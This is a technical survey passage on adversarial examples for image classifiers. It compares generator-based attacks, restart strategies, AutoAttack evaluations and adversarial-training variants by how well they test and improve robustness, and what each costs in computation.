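### Networks that generate adversarial examples

A generator moves the cost of the search into training. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to change any image so that a classifier f gives it a chosen wrong label. In simplified notation, training minimises

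β · D(g(x), x) + D(f(g(x)), q),

where D measures squared difference and β controls how closely the output must resemble the original. The desired output q is the classifier's original list of probabilities, with the target class raised to 1.5 times the highest one and the whole list rescaled to sum to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the third class is the target, q is about 0.39, 0.03 and 0.58.

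This objective targets a point just past the boundary. A ratio of 1.5 between the two highest probabilities is a logit difference of only 0.41, so an output that matches q exactly is barely misclassified.

Baluja and Fischer trained ten generators on MNIST, one for each target digit. Average success ranged from 61.8% to 95.9% across three generator designs and three values of β, and rose as they allowed larger changes. The examples transferred poorly to other networks. One set succeeded 82.5% of the time on the network it was made for, but between 7.7% and 28.9% on four others. When they trained the generators against three networks at once, success rose from 15.7% to 34.7% on one unseen network and from 28.9% to 64.1% on another.

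They also ran 1,000 digits through all ten generators, and for 283 of them every generator reached its target. Each of these digits therefore had adversarial examples with nine different wrong labels, although producing them took ten training runs. The generators succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, so if their successes were independent, only about 18% of digits would have reached all nine wrong labels. The actual figure of 28.3% suggests that some digits are easy to change to any wrong label and others are not. When they applied the generators one after another, every step succeeded for 741 digits, but by the end most of the images were too faded to recognise.

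On ImageNet, they trained 20 generators against one classifier, with four target classes. Success ranged from 0% to 92.1%. Each training run used 6,400 batches of 20 images, or 128,000 passes through the classifier. An attack with 100 steps per image would use as many passes on 1,280 images, so a generator saves computation only when someone wants to attack more images than that. (This ignores the cost of running the generator itself.)

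Baluja and Fischer describe the diversity of their examples as exceptional, but on ImageNet they show it only in pictures. Much of that diversity is between generators with different designs or targets, and each trained generator returns exactly one output per image. The generators trained to output only a change, rather than a whole new image, added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, largely regardless of the input, so they had in effect learned a universal perturbation.

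*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists a later group of class-conditional generators, which take the target class as an additional input, so one training run can cover many wrong labels. Getting several examples with the same wrong label also requires a random input. Diffusion models have one because they turn random noise into an image over many small steps. An attacker can use the classifier's gradient to steer those steps towards a wrong label, then start again from new noise to get another example. The model needs training only once, but each example requires a pass through all the steps.

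## Which adversarial examples help to test or train a model?

A learned distribution or a generator can supply thousands of adversarial examples for one image, but a tester learns little from them if they all show the same failure. Nobody has a complete list of a model's failures to check the samples against, so judging whether they are representative takes indirect measures:

- the average distance between pairs of samples, in pixel values or in logits
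- the number of wrong classes the samples reach
- the number of independent directions among the changes
- the share of samples that also fool networks retrained from new starting weights.

### A thousand samples, one failure

Any of these measures can mislead when used alone. In the linear CIFAR-10 example, suppose an attack shifts every value by seven brightness levels in the harmful direction, and a box around the result lets each value vary by one level either way. A thousand samples from this box are nearly identical and all get the same wrong label, so for a tester they amount to one failure.

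The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the changes span, depends on the reference point. The useful ratio here is the one measured from the original image, which is 1.01 because any two changes point within about 7 degrees of each other. The ratio rises to about 750 when we measure the changes from the samples' own average, because the box extends equally along every axis.

A large distance between adversarial examples doesn't show that they expose different weaknesses, since long steps parallel to a flat boundary can produce very different images that all cross it. Reaching several wrong classes is better evidence of variety, but counting classes can still miss some weaknesses, because more than one may lead to the same wrong class.

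Testing samples on retrained networks shows whether a failure is specific to one training run. Most samples from Shu and colleagues' FGSM box fooled the attacked network but none of the nine others. Those samples matter to anyone using that network, but they are little help in predicting the errors of a retrained one.

### Why evaluators restart their attacks

A single successful attempt on an image is enough to lower robust accuracy. A gradient search can get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but the model still classifies the image correctly. If each run had an independent 10% chance of fooling the model on a certain image, the chance that at least one of 20 runs would succeed is 88%. But if all 20 runs followed nearly the same path, that chance would stay close to 10%.

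A random change within the budget hardly changes the logits, so random starting points have similar logits. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) therefore choose starting points whose logits vary more. For each run, they give every class a random weight between −1 and 1 and take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. An ordinary attack such as PGD then starts from the resulting point.

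On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the logits at these starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for uniformly random starts and 0.43 for two steps of PGD. Attack success improved much less. With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, the new starting points lowered the accuracy of another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network and hardly changed on an MNIST network.

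Some defences look much worse under the more varied attack. Tashiro and colleagues tested six defended CIFAR-10 models. Going from one PGD run to 20 ordinary restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Switching to 20 output-diversified restarts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. The model that ranked third under ordinary restarts fell from 56.5% to 39.5% accuracy and came last.

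In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared five untargeted restarts of APGD with nine runs that each targeted a different wrong class. The targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points, although some of this advantage may come from the four extra runs. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better.

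Changing the loss can matter even more. One defended CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under a targeted version with a loss based on ratios of logit differences. Cross-entropy can fail when the softmax probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computed gradient is zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower.

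### A contest won with 3,000 searches per input

A contest at the 2025 ECML-PKDD conference shows how much repeated searching can shorten adversarial changes. Entrants had to fool a network that uses 87 numbers per collision to distinguish two kinds of simulated particle collision. The score was the share of inputs fooled multiplied by e^(−20D), where D is the average L1 length of the successful changes.

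Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, ran 150 rounds of 20 parallel searches, with 2,500 main steps per search. Some searches started from the original input, the best adversarial example so far, or a random mixture of the two. Ten of the 20 searches in each round started from mixtures of the original with an input from the other class. These mixtures helped with the hardest inputs, where the local gradient was a poor guide.

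A single search of 50,000 steps scored 0.934. One round of 20 searches, with about the same total number of steps, scored 0.956, and the full method scored 0.9756. If all three fooled every input, their changes had average lengths of 0.0034, 0.0022 and 0.0012, so the single search overestimated the distance needed nearly threefold. The rounds also used more varied step sizes, so the starting points may not explain all of the improvement.

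The full method fooled the model on every input within a few rounds and spent most of the remaining time shortening the changes. One search may therefore be enough to show that a model can fail, but it is poor evidence of the distance to the boundary. The gain may differ in size for images, which have far more values. The winners also kept only the shortest successful change for each input, so their result doesn't show how many different failures the searches found.

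### How far past the boundary should training examples be?

Standard adversarial training uses PGD examples that raise the loss as much as the budget allows, so many of them lie deep in the wrong class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that such examples can end up among natural images of another class, which makes both hard to fit. Their friendly adversarial training looks for the misclassified image x′ within the budget that has the smallest loss L(x′, y), subject to

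L(x′, y) − min L(x′, j) ≥ ρ.

Here y is the correct label, the minimum is over all labels j, and ρ is a small margin that keeps the example just past the boundary. In practice, PGD stops a fixed number of steps after the first error. If there is no error, it runs all its steps as usual.

Allowing the search more steps after the first error kept lowering accuracy on unaltered images, but robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps. Stopping at the first error gave less robustness. The most useful examples in these experiments were therefore slightly past the boundary.

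Margin-based training, usually called MMA, sets a separate budget for each image and tries to maximise the image's distance from the boundary. *Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) starts from DeepFool examples, shortens any change that is longer than average, and then shrinks every change by 10%. DeepFool normally overshoots the boundary by 2%, so if the boundary is flat, the shrunken change covers only about 92% of the distance to it. Many of the resulting training images may therefore not be adversarial examples.

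### Training on a distribution

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train on a distribution of changes for each image. The simplest version draws a Gaussian value u for each pixel value and changes the pixel value by ε·tanh(u), which can't exceed the budget ε. It chooses the mean and spread of each Gaussian to maximise

average loss + λ · entropy,

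where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Unlike NATTACK's objective, this one rewards variety. Increasing λ generally improved robustness up to a point, after which robustness fell. This is some evidence that variety itself helps.

The samples were on average 1.95 apart in L2, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. This difference is modest, since two random patterns of +8/255 and −8/255 would be about 2.46 apart. L2 also measures only pixel distance, so the samples may still show the same failures.

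### Do the reported gains hold up?

The table gives the originally reported results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255 at test time. The figures in brackets are for standard PGD training in the same comparison. Networks and attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
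| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.3% (87.3%) | 46.1% (45.8%) |
| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.0% (87.3%) | 49.9% (45.8%) |
| Margin-based | 84.4% (87.1%) | 47.2% (47.0%) |
| Blind | 85.8% (84.0%) | 46.8% (46.6%) |
| A distribution for each image | 86.9% (86.9%) | 50.6% (48.3%) |

The margin-based result did not hold under AutoAttack, a stronger test, where Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 41.44% for the margin-based model and 44.04% for standard PGD training. An attack with five untargeted restarts had left the margin-based model at 50.26%, but targeting nine wrong classes lowered it to 41.74%. In L2, however, AutoAttack lowered the method's reported robust accuracy only from 66.18% to 66.09%.

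The friendly method's gain depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues also combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable answers under attack. With a training budget of 16/255, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 55.47% to 56.07%, but accuracy under C&W fell slightly, from 54.47% to 54.36%. Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. The robust accuracy reported for TRADES was 56.43%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%.

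The test of blind adversarial training was probably too weak. Xie and colleagues found that an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 39.5% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 0% for an undefended network at almost the same budget. Even under the weaker test, blind training clearly failed on MNIST, where its accuracy was 5.8% with a budget of 0.3, compared with 93.8% for PGD training.

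Distributional training gave the largest gain at the same accuracy on unaltered images, but the gain shrank against a better-tuned baseline. With early stopping, a better weight penalty and a larger network, ordinary PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Distributional training with the same settings reached 55.01%, 0.8 points more. The changes to the settings had improved the baseline by 4.8 points, so they mattered more than replacing single examples with distributions.

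More recent models lose less accuracy on unaltered images than early ones did, but Bunzel found in 2026 that the gap to standard models was still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the progress came from better-chosen adversarial examples, because training data and network size have also changed.

### What a useful sample costs

The method that produces many samples with the least computation may need a lot of computation to find different failures. The table gives the estimated number of gradient computations per image, assuming that each ordinary attack takes 20 steps.

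| Method | Before the first sample | Each further sample |
|---|---|---|
| PGD restarts | 20 | 20 |
| Box built from 100 attack results | 2,000 | 0 |
| PARADE region built from 5,000 attack results | 100,000, plus verification | 0 |
| Distribution fitted to one image | 200 | 0 |
| Generator with a random input, once trained | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows use Dong and colleagues' settings. Fitting a distribution as an attack takes 20 steps with ten samples each, and the generator's input includes two gradients. Checking that a sample from a box, distribution or generator fools the model also takes a pass through the model, except in a PARADE region, where the proof shows that every sample does.

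If someone draws 1,000 samples from the box, the computation comes to two gradient computations per sample. If all 1,000 show the same failure, it comes to 2,000 gradient computations for that one failure. The same amount of computation would allow 100 restarts, which might find several failures.

When a model is hard to fool, restarts take many steps for each additional image they fool. On the six defences that Tashiro and colleagues tested, going from one run to 20 ordinary restarts took 380 extra steps per image. Even if the evaluator skips images that the first run fooled, that is between about 7,000 and 58,000 steps for each additional image fooled. Output-diversified restarts took between about 1,200 and 20,000.

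The computation needed for each example matters more in training, because the model keeps changing and old examples go out of date. Friendly adversarial training saves steps by stopping PGD early, but it saves fewer as the model becomes harder to fool. Fitting a separate distribution to each image takes seven steps with five samples each, which made training nearly five times slower than with PGD. Training with generators instead was nearly twice as fast as with PGD. The models trained with generators had robust accuracies of 49.8% and 50.0%, compared with 50.6% for separate distributions and 48.3% for PGD.
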